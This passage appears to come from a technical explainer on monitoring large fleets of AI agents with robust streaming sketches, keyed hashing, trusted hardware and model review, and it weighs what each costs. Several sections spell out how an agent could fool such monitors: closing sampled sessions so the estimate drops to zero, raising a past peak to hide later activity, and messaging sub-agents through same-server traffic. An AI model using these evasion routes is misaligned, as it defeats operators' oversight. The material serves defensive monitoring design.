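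The original learner doesn't work for the other moments because it relies on the geometry of squared lengths. Suppose an agent has one connection to each of 1,024 hosts. It closes the connections to half of them and opens a second connection to each of the others. For $F_2$, the sum $\lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert q\rVert^2$ is $1{,}024 + 1{,}024 = 2{,}048$, which is correct because 512 hosts now have two connections each. For $F_{1.5}$, where each frequency is raised to the power 1.5, the corresponding sum is also 2,048, but the true value is about 1,448.

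The corrector would detect this error, but that would not help the learner. If the learner looks for the multiple of $q$ closest to $z$, measured with the power 1.5, the result is zero, so its guess does not change. The agent can then restore the original connections and divide the hosts in half another way. There are 1,023 such divisions for which the guess never improves.

We can solve this by representing the vectors in a space where squared distances give the statistic of interest. For distinct counts, the space has one coordinate for every combination of host and number of connections, such as "A has 3" or "B has 4". A vector's representation has a 1 in each coordinate that describes the vector and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose two vectors differ only at host B, where one has 4 connections and the other has 0. Their representations differ only at "B has 4" and "B has 0", so the squared distance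 between them is 2. In general, half the squared distance is the number of hosts at which two vectors differ. Since $z+q$ is nonzero exactly where $z$ differs from $-q$, half the squared distance between the representations of $z$ and $-q$ is the number of hosts with open connections. The learner's argument works again in this space.

The algorithm never builds these enormous vectors. To form its guess, it needs only inner products between them. If $f(z)$ is the representation of $z$, scaled so that squared distances equal the statistic $F$ and shifted so that the zero vector stays at zero, then

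$$\langle f(z), f(y)\rangle = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F(z) + F(y) - F(z-y)\right)$$

An ordinary sketch can estimate all three terms on the right. The guess is a weighted combination of earlier queries that caused corrections, and the algorithm stores their sketches and weights. Very large weights would magnify the estimation errors, so the algorithm penalises them when choosing the combination.

The July paper also proves a partial equivalence between ordinary and robust summaries for norms. If a norm has a small linear sketch, it has a fairly small robust turnstile algorithm, though with a worse approximation factor, and the reverse also holds. The first direction depends on a matrix that exists but may be impossible to compute in practice, so the theorem assumes the algorithm is given it.

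### Reducing the memory for the second moment

In November 2026, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* reduced the memory needed for $F_2$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits times a power of $\log n$. An ordinary sketch needs $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ bits, so robustness with deletions no longer requires a higher power of $1/\varepsilon$. At 1% accuracy, replacing $1/\varepsilon^4$ with $1/\varepsilon^2$ reduces memory by a factor of 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. The results have also been verified in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

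The first improvement is to the sequence of sketches. In the February algorithm, whenever a learner changes $v$, the levels below it have to start again because the quantity they are estimating, $\lVert v+q\rVert^2$, has changed. But the update rule implies

$$v' + q = (1+\alpha)(v+q)$$

so the vector has only been multiplied by a known number. The new algorithm multiplies the stored sketches by that number and keeps everything the lower levels have learned. Each sketch then faces about $1/\varepsilon^2$ corrections instead of $1/\varepsilon^4$. With the earlier privacy method, this alone would reduce the memory to $1/\varepsilon^3$.

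The other improvement comes from adaptive data analysis. The rows of an AMS sketch are like a random sample of people, and each $F_2$ estimate is like a survey of them. An agent may overfit its questions to this sample, but the proof shows that some set of nearly equal weights would still make the sample accurate on every question.

The algorithm isn't given those weights, but it can find good enough ones through corrections. It divides the rows into blocks. When two neighbouring blocks give noticeably different answers, it adjusts their weights to bring the answers closer. The last block keeps equal weights and serves as a fixed reference. The limit on corrections falls by a factor of four from one block to the next, so the blocks nearest the reference reveal very little.

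Ignoring logarithmic factors, the older privacy method needs $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ rows to answer $k$ adaptive questions with error $\varepsilon$, and the new one needs $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 10,000 questions and an error of 0.01, that is 20,000 rows instead of a million. A single fixed sketch can't do much better, because with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rows the new method can withstand about $1/\varepsilon^2$ questions, roughly the number Cohen and Stemmer's attack needs to defeat a sketch of that size.

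### When the monitor can only reset an item

The turnstile algorithms require the amount to subtract. Sometimes a monitor can detect only that a value has returned to zero, for example because a process crashed and released all its memory. In a resettable stream, each event either increases an item's value or resets it to zero. One event can also reset every item that meets a condition, such as all records created before midnight, so a monitor can remove expired records without listing them.

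Resets also prevent an error caused by one kind of false report. If an agent reports closing a session it never opened, a turnstile count for that session falls to −1, and a distinct count treats the session as active. A reset leaves the count at zero.

A program usually counts active sessions in such a stream by sampling them. When a session opens, the program adds it to the sample with probability $p$. When a session closes, the program removes it if it was sampled. The estimate is the sample size divided by $p$. If the sample grows too large, the program halves $p$ and keeps each sampled session with probability ½.

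Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust Resettable Streaming*, show how easily this fails:

1. The agent opens a new session.
2. If the estimate rises, the session must be in the sample, so the agent closes it.
3. If the estimate stays the same, the agent leaves the session open.

With $p = 1\%$ and 100,000 sessions, the agent closes about 1,000 and leaves about 99,000 open, but the sample is empty, so the estimate is 0. The agent can also make the estimate far too low without closing any sessions. It inserts each sampled session again, which makes the program randomly decide again whether to keep that session in the sample. Each session then ends up in the sample with probability $p^2$, or 0.01%, and the estimate for 100,000 sessions averages 1,000.

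An honest system could cause the same error. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a load balancer that moves work elsewhere when the estimated load rises. An agent that closes its latest session whenever the monitor slows it down would have a similar effect. Reservoir sampling avoided this problem because events could not be deleted, but here the agent can remove an item after learning that it is in the sample.

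### Hiding which sessions are in the sample

The defence is to publish a noisy sample size, so the agent can't tell whether a particular session is in the sample. Adding fresh noise to each answer isn't enough, because an agent could wait for many answers and average the noise away. To prevent this, the noise would have to grow with the number of answers until it overwhelmed the count.

Cohen and colleagues use the binary tree mechanism, a method from differential privacy for publishing a running total. It divides the stream into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more events. For each block, it calculates the net change in the sample size and adds noise once. To publish a total, it adds up the noisy changes for the blocks that cover the stream so far. After 13 events, it adds those for events 1–8, 9–12 and 13.

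In a stream of a million events, each event belongs to about 20 blocks, so it affects only about 20 noisy numbers. A session's random draw can change the sample size at most twice, when the session enters the sample and when it leaves. Moderate noise is therefore enough to hide that draw, even over a million answers. Each answer combines at most about 20 noisy numbers. The program also uses the noisy total to decide when to halve $p$, because using the exact sample size would reveal too much.

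Given the answers the agent has seen, any open session is still in the sample with probability close to $p$. A theorem about differential privacy then shows that the sample remains representative of whichever sessions the agent has left open. The memory required for $T$ events is on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}\log^{3/2}T \cdot \log(T/\delta)$, about $\log^{3/2} T$ times what the ordinary sketch uses. For a million events, that is a factor of roughly 50, ignoring constants.

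The method also works for sums, such as the total memory that all agents hold. Each agent enters the sample when its usage passes a random threshold, which the program redraws after each reset. The program adds noise only to the part of each agent's contribution that could reveal the threshold. Hiding the whole contribution of a very large agent would take far too much noise. It is also unnecessary, because an agent far above any likely threshold is almost certainly in the sample, so its presence reveals very little about the threshold.

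Cohen and colleagues extend this to statistics that limit the influence of heavy users, such as a total in which each agent's contribution levels off at a cap. They leave $F_2$ as an open problem because the known samplers for it keep permanent random values for each item, which an agent can learn. If the monitor has the value before each reset, it can subtract that value and use a turnstile algorithm instead.

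### Errors that depend on the past peak

The resettable guarantee is weaker than the turnstile one. If $F_t$ is the true value after event $t$, the estimate satisfies

$$|\hat F_t - F_t| \le \varepsilon \max_{t' \le t} F_{t'}$$

The allowed error is a share of the highest value so far, not of the current value. In general, no small sketch can guarantee a small error relative to the current value. Suppose one person inserts a list of hosts into a sketch and sends it to a second person, who resets every host that isn't on a second list. Only hosts on both lists remain, so a sketch with a small relative error would reveal whether the lists overlap. Determining this is known to require a message whose length is proportional to the number of possible hosts.

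If activity stays near its peak, measuring error against the peak instead of the current count makes little difference. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a peak of 100,000 open sessions, the error can be up to 1,000, which is less than 2% of the count when 60,000 sessions are open.

But suppose only 200 sessions are open at night. The estimate can then be anything from 0 to 1,200, and if an agent opens 800 more, the estimate may not rise. Limiting the error to 20 would require $\varepsilon = 0.0002$. Since memory grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, the sketch would have to be 2,500 times as large. An agent could also create this situation on purpose by opening many harmless sessions, closing them, and then doing something it wants to hide.

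A monitor could limit the problem if sessions have a maximum length. If no session lasts more than an hour, the monitor could start a new sketch every hour and begin using it an hour later. By then, every session that was open when the sketch started has closed, so the sketch covers all current sessions. Closing an older session does no harm, because resetting an item that was never added to the sketch has no effect. The allowed error would then depend on the peak over the last hour or two rather than the all-time peak.

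### Adversaries with little memory

The turnstile results hold against an adversary that remembers every event and every answer, although the algorithm has little memory. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues consider adversaries that also have little memory. The weakest of these sees only the latest answer and doesn't know how many events have passed.

If this adversary makes no random choices, it always responds to the same answer with the same event. If the monitor rounds a count of up to a billion to a power of 1.1, it can give only about 220 different answers. The adversary can therefore use only about 220 different items, and the monitor can store them all exactly.

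If the adversary can also toss coins, it may use any number of items, but each answer still determines the probabilities of the next event. We can therefore imagine that it writes a separate random list of events for each possible answer before the stream starts. During the stream, each answer only selects the list that supplies the next event. The state of a linear sketch depends on how far the adversary has read down each list, not on the order in which it switched between them. This leaves few enough possible states that one very reliable sketch can be accurate in all of them.

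If the adversary can keep $k$ bits of memory, it may react to the same answer in $2^k$ ways, so each extra bit doubles the number of lists and the memory bound. Remembering one 32-bit network address would multiply the bound by about four billion. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues leave open whether the bound could grow much more slowly, as a power of $k$.

This makes the result a poor fit for AI agents. A language model's context can hold many thousands of words, and an agent may also write notes to a file, so its memory far exceeds what the bound allows. The result better describes simple software that an agent uses, such as a script that retries a request or switches servers based only on the last response. For the moments from $F_0$ to $F_2$, the 2026 turnstile algorithms also remove the need to restrict memory.

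## What the defences cost to deploy

The resources a defence needs depend mostly on how many separate things the monitor has to count. A hypothetical company runs ten million AI agents on 1,000 machines and wants to know how many different hosts each agent contacts per day. Each agent contacts a host every ten seconds on average, so the fleet produces a million events per second. Most contacts are repeats, since a typical agent uses only 50 different hosts in a day. The whole fleet uses 100 million different hosts in a day.

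For each agent, the monitor keeps a HyperLogLog sketch with 2,048 six-bit registers. Each sketch takes about 1.5 kilobytes and has a standard error of 2.3%.

### Memory for the whole fleet

| What the monitor keeps | Per agent | Ten million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact list of 50 hosts | 400 bytes | 4 GB |
| One sketch | 1.5 kB | 15 GB |
| 15 copies (differential privacy) | 22.5 kB | 225 GB |
| 73 copies (sketch switching with reuse) | 110 kB | 1.1 TB |
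| 218 copies (sketch switching) | 327 kB | 3.3 TB |

One sketch per agent fits easily on a single server, but 218 copies per agent would fill the memory of seven servers with 512 gigabytes each, the size used in the *TRUSTSKETCH* experiments (Cheng, Apostolaki and colleagues, 2024).

The figure of 218 copies assumes a count that can reach a billion. If an agent can contact at most a million hosts, 146 copies are enough, and the fleet needs 2.2 terabytes. The proof by Woodruff and Zhou uses more than 1,600 copies, each accurate to within 1.25%. If 1.25% has to cover four standard errors, each copy needs about 110,000 registers, which brings the total to about 139 megabytes per agent, or 1.4 petabytes for the fleet. An exact list of 17 million hosts would fit in the same 139 megabytes, so an operator would have little reason to use the sketches.

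The table's assumption of 15 copies is even more optimistic. With the constants in the original proof, the private method would take more than 300 petabytes.

The company can avoid the extra copies for this count, because a 128-bit secret key protects a distinct count that only grows. The monitor can hash the agent's name together with the host's, so that one key gives every agent its own hash function. The extra copies add protection against an adversary with unlimited computing power. They matter more for statistics such as $F_2$, where a key doesn't stop an agent from learning the sketch's signs. An AMS sketch with 1,600 eight-byte counters takes 12.8 kilobytes, or 128 gigabytes for the fleet. The $F_2$ of an agent's 8,640 daily contacts can grow by a factor of 1.1 about 190 times, so sketch switching would need about 190 copies, or around 24 terabytes for the fleet.

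### When an exact list is cheaper

Of the options in the table, a list of 50 hosts uses the least memory and is the most accurate. It takes less memory than a sketch, and an agent can't make it wrong. Adding a four-byte count for each host brings the total to 6 gigabytes and gives $F_2$ exactly too.

If an agent contacts a million hosts, its list grows to 8 megabytes. The monitor can limit this by keeping a list until it reaches 192 hosts, when it is as large as a sketch, and then switching that agent to sketches. If 1% of agents pass this point, 218 copies for each of them take 33 gigabytes, instead of 3.3 terabytes for all agents. The list also reduces the number of copies needed, because it covers the early growth in the count. Between 192 and a million hosts, the count can grow by a factor of 1.1 only about 90 times, so each agent needs about 90 copies and the total falls to 13.5 gigabytes.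 A hostile fleet could push every agent past 192 hosts at once, but the monitor would detect this because it counts exactly up to that point.

For the fleet as a whole, the monitor may not need a sketch, because the 100 million hosts take only 800 megabytes as 64-bit identifiers, or 1.6 gigabytes in a half-empty hash table. Making a single fleet-wide sketch robust also takes little memory, since its 218 copies occupy only 327 kilobytes. The memory becomes large only when the monitor keeps that many copies for each of ten million agents.

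Exact sets take computing time. Melis (2026), in *Adaptive Hashing*, quotes an estimate that Google spends at least 2% of its total computing on C++ hash tables. An agent could also slow a table down by choosing items that land in the same place. Yoo and Chen (2021), in *Secure Keyed Hashing on Programmable Switches*, note that the standard libraries of Python, PHP, Rust and Ruby use SipHash, a keyed hash function, to prevent this. An exact set therefore benefits from a secret key too, although the key protects only its speed.

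Sketches become worthwhile when the monitor tracks far more items. For 100 billion different request texts, the 64-bit fingerprints alone would take 800 gigabytes.

### Keyed hashing on servers and switches

On a server, hashing with a secret key takes very little compute at this scale. Yoo and Chen measured 33 million SipHash computations per second on one processor core with 16-byte inputs. At that rate, hashing the fleet's million events per second would take about 3% of a core. With 218 copies that each need their own hash value, hashing would take about seven cores, and fetching all those registers from memory would take additional time.

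Faster functions exist for longer inputs such as request texts. *Fast keyed hash/pseudo-random function using SIMD multiply and permute* (Alakuijala, Cox and Wassenberg, 2016) introduced HighwayHash, which is 5.2 times as fast as SipHash on inputs of one kibibyte. It can also produce 256 bits of output without extra computation. A HyperLogLog sketch of this size needs about 40 bits of hash output, so one hash computation could serve six copies of the sketch.

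Secure hashing is harder on network switches, which have built-in circuits for CRC, the public error-detection code, but none for a secure hash. *Data-Plane Security Applications in Adversarial Settings* (2021) described salted and keyed data structures as hard to add to switches without losing performance. Yoo and Chen showed the same year that a switch can compute a secure hash, though slowly. A switch passes each packet through a fixed series of stages, and a secure hash needs more steps than one pass allows. Their program runs HalfSipHash, a smaller version of SipHash, and sends the packet through again until the hash is complete.

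| Input | Hashes per second on one switch |
|---|---|
| 8 bytes | 304 million |
| 16 bytes | 150 million |
| 24 bytes | 90 million |
| 32 bytes | 67 million |

This is far more than our fleet needs for its contacts, but a switch has to handle every packet. Yoo and Chen say their program runs at about a tenth of the switch's full packet capacity. They suggest hashing only some packets, such as the first in each connection. This doesn't affect a distinct count, because repeats never change it, but it would make a count of packets wrong.

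HalfSipHash also has a short, 64-bit key. The Linux kernel documentation's *SipHash* page calls such a key easy to find by brute force and warns programmers not to let the outputs leave the kernel. At the speed Yoo and Chen measured on a processor, one core would take about 22,000 years to try every key, but an attacker can use many cores or faster hardware. *P4Chaskey* (Francisco, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) improves on this with a function that has a 128-bit key and can process inputs of up to 16 bytes in a single pass on a newer switch, the Tofino 2.

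HyperLogLog also has to find the first 1 in a string of bits, which Landau Feibish and colleagues describe as challenging for current switches. They explain a simpler method, used in a system called BeauCoup, that only tests whether a distinct count has passed a threshold. In the basic form, a hash function assigns each host one of 32 "coupons", and the switch raises an alarm when an agent has collected all 32, which takes 130 different hosts on average. Each agent's record takes only 32 bits, or 40 megabytes for the fleet without the agents' names, but the alarm is imprecise. The number of hosts needed to trigger it has a standard deviation of about 39, so some agents will set it off at 90 and others at 170. Yoo and Chen list BeauCoup among the systems an attacker could manipulate because its original design used CRC.

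Both keyed programs were built for Tofino switches, and Cheng and colleagues report that Intel has discontinued that product line. They expect monitoring on servers to become more important as a result.

### Protecting the key and the sketch with trusted hardware

A secret key is useless if an agent can break into the monitor's machine and read the key. Cheng and colleagues' TrustSketch guards against this by running the sketch in an enclave, the protected memory of a trusted execution environment. Between the network card and the enclave, packets still travel through ordinary memory, where an intruder could add, drop or alter them. To detect such tampering, the enclave and the card each compute a keyed hash of the packet headers they have processed, and they compare the results once a second.

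Cheng and colleagues tested TrustSketch with eight kinds of sketch. It reduced throughput by 7%, added 6 microseconds of delay, and used 1.9% of the network card's processing capacity and 0.53% of its memory. It also needs two more processor cores than a simpler design. When the researchers injected packets that bypassed the sketch, TrustSketch detected the attack within a second.

TrustSketch doesn't see traffic between two virtual machines on the same server, because that traffic never reaches the network card. An agent could exchange messages with its sub-agents this way without affecting the count. TrustSketch also doesn't stop an agent from choosing its contacts to skew the sketch's results, since the sketch would process those contacts correctly.

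The sketches in these tests took between 5 and 800 kilobytes, whereas our fleet's sketches need 15 gigabytes. *Fides* (2025) describes a cloud machine with 3.875 gibibytes of protected memory. The fleet's sketches would fill four of these machines, and 218 copies would fill nearly 800. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2022) found that performance worsened abruptly once a program's data outgrew the protected memory. One way around this is to keep only the key and the hashing inside the enclave, and the registers outside it. An agent that read the registers would learn little about new hosts, but it could overwrite the registers.

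Enclaves can also leak information through the pattern of memory locations a program uses. *OblivSketch* hides this pattern, but according to the paper, doing so for data stored outside the enclave can slow queries.

### Algorithms with proofs but no measurements

Anyone can download an ordinary sketch or a keyed hash function and measure it. Sketch switching, difference estimators and the algorithms for streams with deletions seem to exist only as theorems, with no published implementation. Sketch switching would be easy to implement, since it runs ordinary sketches side by side. It is hard even to estimate how much memory the others would need.

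*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* has the best bound for $F_2$ with deletions, $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits times some power of $\log n$. The theorem doesn't give the power. With a billion possible items, $\log_2 n$ is about 30, so at 10% accuracy the power decides everything:

| Power of $\log n$ | Memory, with a constant of 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 kilobytes |
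| 5 | 300 megabytes |
| 6 | 9 gigabytes |
| 10 | 7 petabytes |

Exact counters for a billion items take 8 gigabytes, so the algorithm saves memory only if the power is below about 6. The computer-checked proof confirms only that the theorem is true, so an engineer would still have to work out the constants, write the program and test it.

Robust distinct counts with resets may be closer to practical use. Cohen and colleagues call their algorithms simple to implement. The algorithms mainly add about 20 noisy running totals to an ordinary sample.

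### Combining counts from many machines

An operator who runs 1,000 machines would normally build a sketch on each and merge them. Merging requires a shared hash function, as Cohen and colleagues point out, and the attacks on mergeable distinct counts exploit this shared function.

The problem is worse if sessions can close. Cohen and colleagues' work on resettable streams shows that any robust sketch that is mergeable or linear must grow as a power of the stream's length. This limit doesn't apply to their own small sketches because they can't be merged.

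Memory that grows as a power of the stream's length can still be practical for a single fleet-wide count. Using differential privacy, a monitor can give about $k^2$ answers with $k$ ordinary sketches, and machines can merge each of the $k$ sketches separately. A monitor that answers once a second gives 86,400 answers a day and needs about 294 copies, or 441 kilobytes, ignoring constants and logarithms. If it answers after every event, it needs about 294,000 copies, or 441 megabytes, and storing the exact set of hosts takes only about twice that.

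But the machines also have to send their sketches. If 1,000 machines each send a 441-kilobyte mergeable robust sketch every second, the network carries 441 megabytes per second. Sending this fleet's raw events instead, at 16 bytes each, would take only 16 megabytes per second.

The company has several alternatives to merging:

- **Central processing.** Every machine forwards its events to one server, which runs a robust algorithm on the combined stream. The 16 megabytes per second are easy to carry, and 218 copies of one sketch fit in 327 kilobytes. The server is a single point of failure, though, and it can't process a stream that is too large to forward, such as every packet in a data centre.
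- **Separate local estimates.** Each machine runs its own robust sketch and reports a number. This works for counts per agent if each agent stays on one machine, and for totals such as the number of tool calls. It fails for the number of different hosts. If every machine reports 500,000, the fleet may have contacted 500,000 hosts or 500 million.
- **A coordinated protocol.** The machines exchange short messages as the stream runs, and all switch to a new copy of the sketch when the answer changes. *$L_p$ Sampling in Distributed Data Streams with Applications to Adversarial Robustness* takes this approach for growing counts. With 1,000 servers and 10% accuracy, its bound comes to 12.5 kilobytes of messages, before logarithmic factors. Unlike merging, it can't combine records that the machines collected before anyone asked the question.
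- **Exact sets.** Each machine forwards a host's identifier the first time it sees it. With 50 hosts per agent, this is at most 500 million identifiers, or 4 gigabytes a day, which averages 46 kilobytes per second. The central server removes duplicates and has the exact answer.

In our example, the exact set is the most accurate and simplest option, and it needs far less bandwidth than forwarding every event. It uses 1.6 gigabytes of memory, which is far more than 218 copies of one central sketch but still little for a server. The comparison would change if most events involved new items, because each machine would then forward nearly every event.

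Even a single switch can have this problem. Landau Feibish and colleagues explain that switches often contain several processing pipelines with separate memories, so packets from one agent may update different counters. Count-Min tables are easy to merge, but the summaries produced by Space Saving, a popular method that finds heavy hitters and stores their names, are not.

### Slower alerts and broken histories

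Publishing rounded answers protects a sketch because the agent sees fewer changes, but the monitor sees fewer changes too. Suppose the monitor should flag any agent that contacts 1,000 hosts, and the published answers are accurate to within 10%. The true count may reach 1,111 before the answer passes 1,000. This can delay the flag by about one second for an agent that scans 100 new hosts per second, and by about 18 hours for one that adds a host every ten minutes.

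The monitor could flag agents at 900 instead, which guarantees an alert by the time the count reaches 1,000. It would then also flag some agents that have contacted only 819 hosts. A few extra false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for an earlier warning about an agent that is about to steal data.

Random errors matter more in a large fleet, even without an attack. Suppose 100,000 agents legitimately contact almost 1,000 hosts a day. The sketch's standard error at that count is 23 hosts. To limit false alarms among these agents to about one per day, the monitor would have to set its threshold near 1,100, about 4.3 standard errors above 1,000. With exact counts, it could raise the alarm at 1,001.

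Landau Feibish and colleagues report that reading a sketch out of a switch takes significant time, and that splitting analysis between the switch and ordinary software is orders of magnitude slower than doing it all on the switch. More frequent reports make combined counts more accurate but use more bandwidth. The researchers also describe counting the last 30 seconds with four ten-second sketches, using three while the switch clears the fourth. For our fleet, that would raise memory use from 15 to 60 gigabytes before adding any protection.

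Changing the hash key can hide slow activity. Suppose the monitor merges the sketches of each team of agents and changes the shared key every day. A team contacts the same 200 hosts daily, plus 40 new ones. Each daily estimate is about 240, but the team contacts 1,400 different hosts over 30 days. The daily sketches show only that the total is between 240 and 7,200.

A second set of sketches with a key that lasts all month would solve this for another 15 gigabytes. But if the monitor doesn't release those estimates until the month ends, the alarm that the team has passed 1,000 hosts will come about ten days late. An exact list has no key to change. For this team, it would take about 11 kilobytes and let the monitor raise the alarm on the twentieth day.

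### Logs, counters and full review

With both exact lists and sketches, someone must choose the question in advance. If investigators later want to know which agents contacted a particular host on Tuesday morning, the company needs a log. At 16 bytes per event, the fleet's log grows by 1.4 terabytes a day, or about 41 terabytes a month. Tsoukatos and colleagues log every message between agents in an ordinary database, with software that guarantees each step runs exactly once even after a crash. But they tried it only in a small simulation and give no cost figures, so their results don't show how well such a log works for millions of agents.

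To compare methods that count with methods that read, we also need to know how much text the agents produce. Suppose each agent generates a million tokens a day.

| Method | What it guarantees | Resources for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lists per agent | Correct counts, whatever the agents do | 4 GB of memory |
| Misra–Gries with a million counters | Lists every request text above a millionth of the total | 40 MB of memory |
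| Keyed distinct-count sketches | Errors of a few percent while the key is secret | 15 GB of memory |
| Exact log | Answers to later questions about recorded events | 1.4 TB of storage a day |
| Model reads a random 1% | A 1% chance of reading any given trajectory | 100 billion tokens a day |
| Model reads everything | No proven bound on what it misses | 10 trillion tokens a day |

Prices for language models vary widely and change within months, so the figures here assume $1 per million tokens and $1 per gigabyte of memory per month, and they scale in proportion to those prices. Full review by a model costs $10 million a day, and a 1% sample costs $100,000 a day. One sketch per agent costs $15 a month, and 218 copies, which take up 3.3 terabytes, cost about $3,300 a month. Even the 218 copies cost almost nothing compared with full review.

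A model that reads a trajectory can recognise a stolen key or a harmful request that counts can't identify, so the choice doesn't depend on price alone. OpenAI chose to review nearly all of its internal coding agents' activity. A random sample reliably finds only common problems. If 300 trajectories contain the same kind of misbehaviour, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but it will probably miss a single theft. Random sampling is safe from adaptive agents as long as they can't tell which trajectories the model will read.

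Cheap counts are therefore most valuable for deciding what a model should read. If they flag one agent in 10,000, the model reads a billion tokens a day instead of 10 trillion, which costs $1,000 a day at a dollar per million tokens. An agent that makes a count too low also avoids the model's review, so the count's accuracy matters more than its price suggests.

### Is worst-case robustness worth paying for?

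One reason to deploy these defences is that a manipulated sketch looks normal. Operators usually choose a sketch's size by replaying recorded traffic, and Landau Feibish and colleagues note that errors on real traffic are often much smaller than the proofs allow. But recorded traffic can't react to the monitor, so a sketch that passes this test may still fail against an agent that adapts. A proof that holds against every possible strategy also covers strategies nobody has thought of. This matters for agents because many copies may share what they observe, and training may adapt them to the monitor without anyone intending it. For a few fleet-wide statistics, this protection takes kilobytes or megabytes of memory.

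The argument against deploying robust algorithms is that simpler measures already prevent the known attacks. A secret key is enough to protect a growing distinct count if each agent's sketch has its own hash function. Other sketches keep their ordinary guarantee if the agent sees nothing that depends on them. Both methods use software that engineers have tested for years, while a new robust algorithm could contain mistakes that do more damage than the attack it was meant to stop. The money might also be better spent elsewhere, such as on having a model read more trajectories.

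For our fleet, the second case is stronger for counts per agent, where exact lists and keyed sketches take gigabytes and copies take terabytes. It is weaker for estimates of $F_2$ or of individual frequencies that trigger immediate blocks, because a key doesn't protect these estimates and the blocks reveal information. For these, the company should count exactly if it can and use copies otherwise. It should also be wary of merged sketches that answer millions of queries with one key, since Cohen and colleagues proved that an attacker can eventually defeat any such sketch, however the monitor reads it.
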